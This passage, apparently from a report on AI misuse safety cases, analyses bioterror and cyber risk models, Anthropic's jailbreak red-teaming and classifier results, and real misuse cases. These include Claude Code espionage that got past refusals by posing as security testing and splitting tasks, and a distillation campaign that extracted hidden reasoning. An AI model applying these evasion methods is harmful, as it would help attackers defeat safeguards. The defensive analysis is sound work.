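Later work replaces some of these assumptions with more detailed estimates. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates the annual risk that a lone attacker causes an epidemic. Its model has six parameters and divides the population by scientific training, so it can show how AI changes the number of people capable of an attack.

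It also drops the fixed number of attempts. In a scenario where AI gives substantial technical and planning help, Righetti assumes that the share of science graduates who try in a given year doubles. The annual probability of an epidemic then rises from 0.15% to 1.0%, before any mitigations. Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) reviewed the work and gave median estimates of 0.1% and 0.6%.

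The reviewers broadly agree with Righetti's central figures, but Righetti's 90% range for the higher-risk scenario runs from 0.15% to 13% a year. The bottom of that range equals the central estimate without AI help, and the top is more than 80 times that. A developer could pass or fail a risk threshold depending on which part of the range it used.

Those figures leave out the effect of safeguards. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked forecasters about this effect directly in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. The results appear in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. The researchers asked 46 experts and 22 leading generalist forecasters about the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people.

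The median expert put the baseline at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to carry out a key piece of laboratory work. It fell back to 0.4% with measures against jailbreaks and a legal duty on suppliers of synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders. These estimates correspond roughly to the uplift model's three scenarios. Together, the measures reduce the uplift from 0.95 percentage points to 0.1, but the forecast doesn't show how much of that reduction comes from the AI developer's own safeguards and how much from screening by suppliers.

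Expert judgement is also an input to treat with care. Most participants expected AI not to match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test until after 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute and its partner SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025.

Researchers can test some of these judgements. In 2025, the organisation Active Site ran a randomised trial of whether access to AI models improved people's laboratory skills. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, superforecasters predicted the results more accurately than specialists in biosecurity or virology. Most forecasters then slightly lowered their estimates of the risk of a large outbreak. They also predicted that if a future trial found a fivefold improvement from AI, the likelihood of an outbreak would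 only double, so they didn't expect risk to rise in proportion to laboratory skill.

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) want developers to make such measurements standard practice, with conventional tools as the comparison. This would improve the evidence for p_none and p_pre, but less so for *T*, because volunteers in a trial can't show how long someone intent on mass harm would persist.

### Later estimates of cyber risk

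In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) estimate four factors separately: the number of attackers, how often each one tries, the chance of success and the damage. They apply this method to nine types of attack, from phishing to espionage. For each factor, they draw repeatedly from the range of values that experts consider plausible, which produces a range of possible risks.

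With the AI systems available in 2025, the estimated risk rose in seven of the nine scenarios, and no single factor explained all seven increases. This is weak evidence against the assumption that AI affects risk only through the time an attack requires. Human experts estimated the effect of AI for only one scenario, and the rest of the estimates came from a language model simulating experts. Where the two could be compared, the humans estimated much larger increases, sometimes more than ten times as large. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

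They also leave safeguards out, reasoning that determined attackers can currently get past them. They suggest that future versions could multiply the risk by the probability that an attacker gets unrestricted access.

A companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), proposes that a developer use estimates from this kind of model as evidence for particular claims in a safety case, such as a claim about the probability that annual damage exceeds a given sum. Such a probability would add to the example case, whose uplift model gives only an average. A 1% chance of 1,000 units of damage has the same average as a certain loss of 10 units, but a regulator might treat them very differently.

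*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) recommends Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how the probability of each event depends on others. It uses phishing as a case study and considers AI-enabled countermeasures as well as AI-enabled attacks. Such a network could represent a jailbreak that defeats several safeguards at once, if its designers linked the jailbreak to each of those safeguards. But any model of cyber risk needs frequent revision, and *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) points out that many organisations don't share data about breaches.

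Anterola and colleagues bring safeguards back into the calculation. They multiply the number of attacks, the chance of success and the harm per success, add up the results for different kinds of attack, and subtract the harm that would occur without AI. Then they multiply the AI-enabled harm by an exposure factor that reflects how the developer releases the model. The factor is 1 for public access through the developer's own service. It should be lower for access limited to vetted users, and may be above 1 for a model that anyone can download and modify.

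For a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, their central estimate is that public access would add $67.9 billion of harm a year. Reducing this to $1 billion would require cutting exposure to 1/67.9, or about 1.5%, of its level under public access. They take the $1 billion benchmark from a California law on AI safety, which applies it to a single incident, so they use it only as a rough reference for annual harm.

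The 1.5% is very uncertain. It depends on an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. If the extra harm changes in proportion, the target could be from about 7.4% to 0.74%. The calculation also assumes that AI brings no benefit to defenders. About 73% of the extra harm comes from phishing, email fraud against businesses and common malware, the areas where Anterola and colleagues think defensive AI is most mature. Excluding that share would still leave about $18 billion, so their conclusion about public access doesn't depend on it.

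They acknowledge that the exposure factors are their own guesses, and they describe 1.5% as a target for auditors to check, not as evidence that any existing safeguards achieve it. When they applied the same method to biological misuse, they found too little evidence to produce a number.

In the worked example, the safeguards let through 3 of the 38 units of uplift, equivalent to an exposure factor of about 8% relative to the unguarded assistant. The 2025 uplift model can produce such a figure from red-team hours, but only for slow attacks that need many requests. For fast cyberattacks, Anterola and colleagues would need other measurements, including how often identity checks accept the wrong person, how often jailbreaks succeed and how often attackers escape monitoring. They warn that some of these figures may not be public.

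## Anthropic's 2025 weapons-misuse safeguards report

When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with a basic science education make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. It therefore couldn't rely on an inability argument. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) argues instead that the safeguards were good enough. It is a public version of an internal document, with sensitive details removed.

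A companion report, Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), describes the new protections as a precaution, because the company had not determined whether Claude Opus 4 needed them. At launch, the classifiers covered only biological weapons, although the policy behind them also concerned chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons.

The safeguards report has much the same parts as AISI's example case: a standard to meet, an attacker model, test results and a list of ways an attacker might still succeed. Unlike the example case, it has no tree of claims.

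### A standard without a number

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the protections its models need as they become more capable. For this level of capability, it required measures that "make us robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model, but it didn't specify how robust. Anthropic interpreted this as a requirement to identify the most salient and likely paths by which AI could help individuals obtain and use these weapons, and to put significant obstacles on those paths. Only harm beyond what attackers could cause with 2023 tools counts.

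AISI's example case compares an estimated risk with a numerical threshold. Anthropic declined to give either number, arguing that nobody has yet shown empirically that AI helps people build such weapons, so there are no solid real-world statistics for an estimate. This is a fair objection to the uplift model, whose results depend heavily on guesses about how many people will try and how long they will persist.

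Anthropic treats an average of 50 hours to defeat an earlier version of the safeguards as evidence of a significant obstacle, but gives no threshold below which the result would have counted as failure.

Anthropic defends its reading by saying that when it made the commitment, universal jailbreaks were widely available and almost anyone could use them, and it aimed to change that. It acknowledges that others might read the policy more strictly, as requiring protection against unlikely paths too, or safeguards that never fail, but it rejects those readings as disproportionate. Anthropic therefore wrote the standard, interpreted it and judged that it had met it.

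### An attacker who needs weeks of help

The attacker is an individual or group with a basic technical background. Anthropic consulted specialists, including some from the consultancy Deloitte and the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, and concluded that the most important threats take weeks or months to carry out. A non-expert would need persistent guidance throughout, involving dozens of queries.

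Such an attacker needs a universal jailbreak that is "highly effective", meaning that the answers remain detailed and correct. Anthropic said in its launch announcement that the new measures did not aim to stop non-universal jailbreaks or to keep users from extracting single facts that are already commonly available.

The main doubt about this model is that one session might be enough for an attacker, who could get a detailed plan in an afternoon and then spend months carrying it out without the assistant. Anthropic says it can't be confident about how likely this is, but it provisionally excludes such attacks from its main analysis. It expects its safeguards to reduce the risk from them too, but is less confident of this. Outsiders can't easily check the decision to exclude them, because Anthropic keeps the details of its threat models internal.

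Anthropic relies mainly on real-time classifiers to stop the attacker it assumes. It also uses slower monitoring of past conversations, a bounty programme, outside firms that watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks, and procedures for fixing the jailbreaks it learns about. Some vetted customers get access without the blocking classifiers.

### The two large red-team exercises

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the first exercise, which tested a prototype of these classifiers. Their name comes from a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. A language model generates examples from this list, and the developers train the classifiers on them.

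Anthropic's safeguards report describes this as a test against 405 invited red-team members who spent over 3,000 hours on it. The paper estimates that only 183 were active, meaning they made at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked them at least three times. The figure of 3,000 hours is cautious, since the central estimate was 4,720 (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417), or about 26 hours per active tester. That estimate relies partly on participants' own reports of their time.

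The testers had ten forbidden questions and could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. They submitted 113 reports. None contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model would give, and no report contained more than five answers that matched the unguarded model's detail.

But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's Claude.ai service, so the result is weak evidence about a product people would pay for. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the refusal rate was impractically high. They also found that the most successful testers mostly exploited weaknesses in the automatic grading, for example with very long answers that happened to contain the right terms.

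One apparent universal jailbreak instead resulted from a software error outside the classifier. The error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens (words or parts of words) after the classifier had flagged an answer.

The second exercise was a public challenge in February 2025, with eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web page with the same title as the paper, reports 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of work. Nobody answered all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two days.

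The safeguards report adds that each of the four needed at least an estimated 33 hours, with a mean of 50. It also clarifies that the 339 are only those who got past the first question. Since this leaves out anyone who tried and failed at that stage, the success rate among everyone who took part was probably below 1.2% (four out of 339).

Anthropic judged that one of the four successful participants, a team of two, had found a universal jailbreak, and that another had found a borderline one. The other two had answered every question without meeting the contest's definition of universal. The mean of 50 hours is therefore the time it took to complete the challenge, and only one or two of the four cases involved the kind of jailbreak that Anthropic worries about most.

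An attacker who is prepared to work for months can spare 50 hours. The amount of work that remained after the first successes is more reassuring. After seven questions had been answered, the last one still took at least three hours of active effort. The sixth took at least 40 rounds of feedback from the automatic grader, which a real attacker would not have. Anthropic also did not patch the classifiers during the challenge, but it would try to patch them in deployment.

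Anthropic also compares the quality of answers from successful jailbreaks with those from a model without safeguards. The jailbreak answers scored lower on average on seven of the eight questions and slightly higher on the other (4.8 against 4.4), although Anthropic describes the unguarded model's scores as consistently much higher. Participants had little reason to improve an answer once it had passed, so the scores may understate what their methods could produce.

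The largest limitation, which Anthropic acknowledges, is that both exercises used earlier classifiers. The production classifiers were smaller and had to refuse fewer harmless requests, so they might be easier to defeat. Attackers might also ask questions that are easier to get answered than the test questions, and people would learn how to attack this kind of system.

### From the old classifiers to the release candidate

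Anthropic ran automated tests to connect the old results to the new system. One test used attacks from the earlier bounty programme that had extracted at least half the detail of an unguarded answer. The classifiers from the first exercise blocked 93.1% of these attacks and the release candidate blocked 98.3%, reducing the share that got through by about three-quarters.

The new classifiers could handle old attacks, but results on any fixed dataset are weak evidence about what people would try next. The same applies to a larger test, in which the release candidate blocked 99.7% of 10,000 disguised versions of 25 harmful biology questions.

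Before the launch, Anthropic also ran a short bounty programme on the unreleased classifiers, this time guarding Claude Sonnet 3.7. The programme and other red teaming found a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks. Anthropic says it had effective fixes for all of them, and that most of the extracted information was badly degraded. It doesn't give hours or success rates for this work, though these figures would have been more informative than another test on old attacks.

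### Retraining after a jailbreak

Anthropic expected people to find more jailbreaks, so its case also depends on fast repairs. To test such repairs, it split about 16,000 prompts from the first red-team exercise into an earlier and a later half. A language model generated variations on the attacks in the earlier half, and Anthropic trained a classifier on those variations. The attack success rate in the later half then fell from 11% to 0.53%.

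Splitting the data by date is sensible, since a developer has to use past attacks to stop future ones. But the attacks in both halves came from the same programme and probably had a lot in common. According to the companion report, retraining helps less with attacks unlike those in the training data. 0.53% of roughly 8,000 prompts is still about 42 successes. If even one used a universal jailbreak, an attacker could keep using that jailbreak.

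The retraining also made the classifier block more harmless material. On a set of graduate-level biology questions, false alarms rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic thought more examples of harmless biology could fix this.

Creating a new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one to two hours, but deploying it could take days. Anthropic expected many fixes to take one to ten days. More fundamental weaknesses might take weeks or months to fix.

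### The trial with novices

Appendix C of the safeguards report describes a small trial testing whether a jailbreak helps novices. Anthropic recruited 24 people with scientific or technical backgrounds but no biology experience, and asked them to spend up to 16 hours writing a detailed plan to acquire an infectious virus. One group had only the internet, a second had a model without safeguards, and the third had a model with safeguards and a tool that applied an expert's jailbreak. Biosecurity specialists graded the plans.

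The group with the unguarded model did significantly better than both other groups. Anthropic found no statistically significant difference between the jailbreak group and the internet group, even though the jailbreak group had three days instead of two because of technical problems.

With eight people in each group, a standard test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about one and a half standard deviations, which is very large, so the trial may have missed moderate help from the jailbreak. The gap between the jailbreak and the unguarded model is firmer evidence, and suggests that this jailbreak made the model much less useful.

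Anthropic warns against assuming that all jailbreaks degrade a model's performance equally, and its later research supports the warning. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured how two attacks affected Claude Opus 4 on a set of difficult science questions. Accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one attack and to 49% with the other. The researchers concluded that attackers could probably find methods that reduce accuracy less.

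### The seven threat variants

The safeguards report lists seven ways in which an attacker might still get persistent help:

1. The attacker uses a highly effective universal jailbreak that anyone can find by searching the internet.
2. The attacker finds such a jailbreak alone and keeps it private.
3. The attacker gets a private jailbreak from someone else, for example on a black market.
4. The attacker exploits an exemption for trusted users, either by winning approval or by stealing an approved customer's access key.
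5. The attacker steals the model's weights and runs it without safeguards.
6. Somebody else steals the weights and makes an unguarded version widely available.
7. The attacker does none of these things, and instead gets help by asking about seemingly harmless topics.

Anthropic considers the first variant the most likely and gives it by far the most attention. It calls the others unlikely, based mostly on judgement.

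Anthropic argues that an attacker who wants a private jailbreak would have to find it well before bounty hunters, other testers and people who post jailbreaks online do. Bounties of up to $26,000 encourage those people to keep looking. If a skilled tester needs 50 hours, the top bounty pays $520 an hour. That bounty is also close to the whole budget of the novice in AISI's example, who has less than $30,000. But someone who sells the same jailbreak to several buyers might earn more than the bounty, so Anthropic planned to watch black-market prices.

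The arguments about stolen weights depend on the company's security. According to its policy's version history (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic narrowed the relevant security standard on 14 May 2025, eight days before the launch. The standard already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, and the change excluded other sophisticated insiders too. Anthropic's compliance with the standard is therefore not evidence against the fifth and sixth variants where they involve these newly excluded insiders.

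The seventh variant is hard to assess in a red-team exercise with fixed questions, because the attacker's questions look legitimate. Deidre McPhillips reported for CNN in September 2026 that Anthropic had described five real cases in which users disguised the purpose of biological research to evade its safeguards.

### One day in five to ten

For the first variant, Anthropic expected highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks to be available on one day in every 5 to 10, or less often, and to degrade the model's answers at least somewhat.

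Suppose the chance that such a jailbreak is available on any given day is 10%, the lower end of that range, and that the days are independent. The chance that none is available in 30 days is 0.9^30, or about 4%, so an attacker who can wait a month has about a 96% chance of at least one day with a working jailbreak. If the daily chance is 20%, the attacker's chance is 99.9%.

So if one day of help were enough, the forecast would offer almost no protection. Anthropic's argument works only if attackers need sustained help. With a 10% daily chance, an attacker would have a jailbreak on only three days in 30 on average, and the chance of having one for seven days in a row that month would be about two in a million.

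Even this depends on what help the attacker needs. Three scattered days could be enough for someone who knows all the questions in advance, because dozens of questions fit into one day. They would be much less useful to someone who has to see what goes wrong in the laboratory and come back with a new question.

The days would not be independent, because a jailbreak that works on Monday will still work on Tuesday unless Anthropic fixes it overnight. Publishing one method may also lead people to similar ones, and a single fix may block several methods at once.

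Suppose instead that a public jailbreak appears every 100 days and works for ten days, the upper end of Anthropic's range for a quick fix. A jailbreak is still available 10% of the time. An attacker who watches for 30 days, starting at a random time, now has only a 39% chance of seeing one, but an attacker who finds it at the start gets ten consecutive days of help. If a jailbreak appeared every 300 days and each fix took 30 days, one would again be available 10% of the time, and some attackers would get 30 consecutive days of help.

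The forecast is therefore incomplete unless it includes how long each opening lasts, because an attacker who needs sustained help would get much less use from ten one-day openings than from one ten-day opening.

Anthropic checked the forecast in its first Risk Report, in February 2026, and said it had not become aware of any publicly known universal jailbreak since May 2025. If one had been available 10% of the time, there should have been about four weeks of availability in those nine months. The forecast therefore looks too pessimistic, although the evidence is weaker if jailbreaks are rare but stay available for a long time. If they appeared at random, once every 300 days on average, and each stayed available for a month, there would be about a 40% chance of seeing none in nine months.

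Anthropic had taken longer than it had hoped to fix jailbreaks it learned about privately, from the bounty programme or outside testers, and it was still working on the most recent one. These jailbreaks don't count against a forecast about public ones, but repair times matter because a public jailbreak would also remain usable until Anthropic fixed it. Anthropic promised to return to the subject in its next Risk Report.

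### Newer classifiers

The May 2025 system used separate classifiers for requests and answers. Cunningham and colleagues tested a system of this type and found that some attacks got past it because a request or an answer looked harmless on its own. Their new design has an "exchange" classifier, which judges the answer in the context of the request.

The report compares four systems using eight target questions. It defines a high-risk vulnerability as an attack that gets more than five of the questions answered with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

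| System | Red-team queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Rate per 1,000 queries | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

Four of the 13 attacks on the separate classifiers got answers to all eight questions, and these took an average of 27 hours to find. That is just over half the 50 hours Anthropic reported in May 2025. The comparison is rough because the tasks and testers differed, but it is consistent with Anthropic's warning that the deployed system might be weaker than the one in the public challenge.

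The production version adds a check on the model's internal activity that uses very little compute. It runs on every conversation and passes about 5.5% of them to a larger classifier, and the system combines the two scores. In about 1,736 hours of testing, nobody found a jailbreak that answered all eight questions in half the detail. Because the refusal rate is 0.05%, this result is much stronger evidence about a usable product than the 2025 prototype's results were.

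Still, the improvement from 0.019 to 0.005 is based on a single vulnerability. If the production version had been as weak as the separate classifiers, testers would have found 3.7 vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 queries, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none.

Cunningham and colleagues also compared pairs of safeguards on about 7,000 recorded jailbreak attempts. The errors of the internal check and the external classifier were more independent of each other than those of two external classifiers, and combining the check with the classifier stopped more attacks than either did alone. This is some evidence for using two different kinds of safeguard instead of two similar ones, but it doesn't justify multiplying their failure rates.

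A bounty programme may not attract the strongest attackers. In tests of the two-stage version, no participant found a jailbreak that got the model to answer every question. Experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks, with substantial effort and automated tools.

By October 2026, automated red-teaming tools had outperformed human bounty hunters in Anthropic's tests. The *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (Anthropic, 2026) reports a comparison of an automated system with human bounty submissions on eight questions and three generations of Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers. The system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 combinations and matched it in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, whereas the bounties had run for weeks or months.

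The system belongs to Anthropic, so a novice couldn't simply use it. But a safety case can now treat 50 hours of skilled human work as a measure of what an attacker needs only if it shows that the attacker has no comparable tool. Anthropic can also use the same technology defensively, to find and fix weaknesses without waiting for reports.

Anthropic has had to decide again how much legitimate work to block. For Claude Fable 5, a 2026 model, it began with a very broad biology classifier and narrowed it after release. Anthropic says that perfecting the classifier first would have delayed general access to the model.

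### From safeguards reports to risk reports

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 and changed how the company presents its case. Risk Reports now cover all of Anthropic's deployed models and generally include what used to go into a safeguards report. The *Frontier Safety Roadmap* sets out the company's plans. A later revision, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect on 8 July.

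The February Risk Report also uses a different standard. Anthropic recommends that every leading developer make a strong argument that individuals and small teams "will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm" by using the developer's products or stealing its weights. This is closer to a claim about uplift than the earlier "significant obstacles" standard was. Anthropic judged that it met the new standard and rated the risk as "very low but not negligible". Its policy page describes the new reports as quantifying risk, but Anthropic still gives no number to support this rating.

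In the *Roadmap*, Anthropic commits to safeguards at least as robust as its initial Constitutional Classifiers, but says it cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers. The baseline is from 2025, so Anthropic could keep this commitment even if attackers with better tools succeeded more often.

The February report shows that parts of the 2025 case had changed:

- Anthropic had given less priority to monitoring past conversations, because the results were not actionable enough. In 2025 it had called this monitoring an important backstop and a possible way to measure how often people found jailbreaks. With less of it, the absence of known jailbreaks is less reassuring.
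- The top bounty had risen to $45,000, and more than 100 people a month were taking part on average.
- One life-sciences company could use up to 10,000 exemptions from the classifiers, and a few hundred other users had them too. People with US security clearances could also use a government version without the classifiers. Anthropic still considered abuse of an exemption unlikely, but now added "though not implausible".
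- Anthropic now called it "plausible" that an attacker would find a private universal jailbreak, where it had previously written "unlikely".
- The list of threat variants had grown to eight, one of them redacted.

Outsiders had checked little of this. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the February report's section on automated research, which is separate from the weapons section. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* calls the new format's greater transparency welcome but notes that the format still relies largely on self-reporting.

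### The traffic without classifiers

In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that the classifiers that block help with biological weapons had not been running on chats with contractors, whom it pays to converse with its models and rate the answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that this lasted from the classifiers' first launch in May 2025 until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced around 133 million exchanges.

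A software setting meant for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging. Outside firms had vetted the contractors, and many of those firms could not have screened out even a fairly unskilled attacker. Anthropic acknowledged that such a person could probably have been hired.

This route isn't among the seven variants of 2025. It required no jailbreak or stolen weights, and Anthropic had not itself vetted the contractors as trusted users. Its output classifiers were off for these contractors for eleven months. In a footnote to its 2025 forecast, Anthropic had said that if the classifiers were down and the model answered harmful queries, it would consider this somewhat worse than a period with a universal jailbreak available.

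Anthropic later had a model check every message people had sent in that period. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, and all but 62 came from Anthropic's teams or red-teaming exercises. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. The company thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. That argument again depends on the assumption that attackers need sustained help.

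Even if the red-team results were all accurate, the classifiers could not protect a platform where they weren't running. A safeguards case therefore needs evidence that the safeguards are switched on for every route to the model. In February, Anthropic had described regular tests that sent the same prompts through its own service and two cloud providers to check that the classifiers blocked the same content. It later said it had not considered the contractor platforms a possible source of risk.

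Anthropic has since changed its February assessment of the risk from "very low" to "low", and says the discovery makes it more likely that similar problems exist elsewhere. Since April 2026, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, has been able to request an outside review of any Risk Report. According to The Next Web, the trust had not requested one for the August report.

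## Monitoring and account bans in real misuse campaigns

Red-team exercises measure how hard it is to get past safeguards. They are weaker evidence about whether a developer would notice someone doing so on its live service, or whether a ban would then stop that person. The main public evidence on those questions comes from developers' own reports of misuse. Three of these reports, one from Anthropic and two from OpenAI, cover espionage, propaganda and the copying of AI models.

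### Espionage through Claude Code

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code, its coding agent, to break into computer networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

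People chose the targets and approved the main steps, while Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness and using it to get into a network, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack.

Claude's training to refuse harmful requests didn't stop the operators. They claimed to work for legitimate security firms that were testing defences, and their software split each attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. Anthropic says it eventually detected the activity because it was sustained. At its peak, the group was making thousands of requests, several per second.

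The case is good evidence that monitoring many requests together can reveal an attack that checking each request separately would miss. It is weaker evidence that the developer can act in time. The report gives no start date, so outsiders can't tell how long the group worked unnoticed. Over the ten days after detection, Anthropic investigated the operation, banned accounts as it identified them, and notified the authorities and some of the affected organisations. By then, bans could not undo some of the damage. Anthropic found signs that the group had passed its continuing access to victims' networks on to other teams, who may not have needed Claude. The report doesn't give the number of accounts or say whether the group came back.

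GTG-1002 was a well-funded, professional group. AISI's example safety case covers only lone novices, so a case like it would not cover such a group. Catching GTG-1002 also doesn't show that Anthropic would catch a novice. A novice who asks three questions a day about a laboratory procedure causes no surge in traffic, although they may be worse at disguising the purpose of their questions.

The gap between the two kinds of attacker may also be narrowing. The group mostly used freely available security tools, and Anthropic warns that less experienced groups may now be able to carry out attacks on this scale.

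### Two influence operations

On 8 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had banned two sets of accounts, one from Russia and one from Iran. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* describes both as covert influence campaigns.

The Russian operators controlled a supposed research organisation in Latin America, whose local employees apparently didn't know whom they were working for. The main aim was to damage Ukraine's reputation in the region. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the operators used ChatGPT to produce fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), however, they mostly used it to write reports to their superiors.

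These reports gave OpenAI an unusually wide but unreliable view of the campaign. In one, the operators claimed to have sent schools in Lima a fake official email in May 2026, and OpenAI found matching stories in the Peruvian and Polish press. The operators also took credit for events they had nothing to do with, as Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) explains. If the Lima claim is true, the campaign had been running for months before the announcement.

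The Iranian group used seven fake journalists to place nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets. The articles OpenAI found date from July 2025 to October 2026. If the group used ChatGPT from the start, it did so for over a year before the ban.

OpenAI doesn't allow access from Russia, but the Russian campaign's operators connected through VPNs, which hide a user's location. The Iranian operators also used VPNs. Neither Antoniuk nor Bot Mutiny reports what first alerted OpenAI or how many accounts it banned. OpenAI rated the Russian campaign's reach at 5 on a six-step scale, the highest it has recorded for an operation it disrupted, so it detected the campaign only after it had spread widely.

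These attackers were organised and patient, with paid staff and contacts at real publications. OpenAI says the two operations closely resembled influence campaigns from before AI, and that AI made some of the work easier. A ban can remove at most the uplift from AI, which for the Russian group was mainly help with paperwork. The novice in the example case would lose much more, because the assistant supplies knowledge the novice lacks.

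It is too early to know whether either group will return, but another Russian operation has. OpenAI first wrote about it in October 2024, under the name "Stop News". A year later, OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) reported that the company had banned more accounts that were trying to make content for it. The operators had also used other companies' AI tools to generate videos.

### Copying a model through thousands of accounts

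Distillation means training one AI model on the output of another. A company that does this without permission may obtain much of a model's capability without the safeguards around it. In July 2026 OpenAI faced a campaign to extract its models' protected reasoning, the working notes a model produces on the way to an answer, which OpenAI withholds from users. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, the operators manipulated the models into reproducing the notes in visible form, without breaking its encryption or getting into a database.

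Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that the activity began at a low level on 1 July. On 24 and 25 July, OpenAI saw 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users that fitted the same pattern. The number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by 28 July, when OpenAI says it fully disrupted the campaign.

The 4,000 users sent an average of four matching prompts each. A limit on suspicious requests per account would have caught few of them, so OpenAI had to recognise the pattern across accounts. Anthropic had faced the same problem in earlier campaigns. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* lists identical patterns of use, shared payment methods and coordinated timing among the signs that linked accounts.

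It isn't clear how quickly OpenAI noticed the activity. Johnson writes that the company first spotted it on 1 July, in which case OpenAI took four weeks to stop it. OpenAI refers to the "earliest observed activity", which could mean that investigators found the first prompts later, when they looked back through the records. The date of discovery matters for a safeguards case like AISI's example, where the developer has a month to correct a problem after discovering it.

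OpenAI banned the accounts, tightened its sign-up controls, expanded its network monitoring and fixed the flaw. It said that people working on behalf of Moonshot AI, a Chinese competitor, were behind a "core cluster" of the activity, but published no technical evidence for this. It told Johnson that it was withholding further information for security reasons. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* reports that China's Ministry of Commerce had already rejected similar American accusations as lacking factual and legal grounds.

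An operation with thousands of accounts is very different from a lone novice, but it provides useful evidence about how hard accounts are to get. If each one took 20 hours to set up, 4,000 accounts would take 80,000 hours, or about 40 years of full-time work, so the operators must have had a much faster way to get them. Johnson reports that, according to security experts, Chinese companies get accounts in bulk on black or grey markets. A novice might be able to buy one there too. A developer that counts the delay from bans towards its safety case, as in AISI's proposed separate test of bans, should therefore check what a replacement account costs on those markets.

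### Counting what developers catch

None of these disclosures gives a detection rate, because a rate also requires the number of attackers who escaped notice. OpenAI has exposed 30 covert influence operations in two and a half years, according to Bot Mutiny, but the total number of operations could be 35 or 300. Malpedia, a catalogue of malware and the groups behind it, lists 37 groups under Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report, and the number of groups that went undetected is again unknown.

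Counts of bans are no better. OpenAI has banned thousands or even tens of thousands of accounts a week in its campaign against distillation, according to 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), a Chinese news report. An increase in bans could mean that detection has improved or that misuse has grown. The attackers that developers catch may also be unusual. GTG-1002 was conspicuous partly because it sent so many requests, and a slower group might have gone unnoticed.

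Discoveries by outsiders offer a partial check on a developer's detection rate. In one case, researchers found that an attacker targeting South Korean banks had left files exposed online, including records of Claude Code sessions. If outsiders found 20 such campaigns without the developer's help, and the developer had already caught 12 of them according to its own records, that would suggest a detection rate of about 60%, at least among attackers careless enough for outsiders to find. The developer would have to disclose the eight it had missed.

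### Planted test accounts

A developer can get a more direct measurement by having testers pose as misusers. People outside the monitoring team would open accounts in the ordinary way, using different payment details and network connections. Each would follow a realistic plan, mixing harmful requests (or safer substitutes) with everyday ones. The staff who review suspicious accounts wouldn't know which were tests. A few people elsewhere in the company would hold a list of the test accounts, so that nobody reported a tester to the police.

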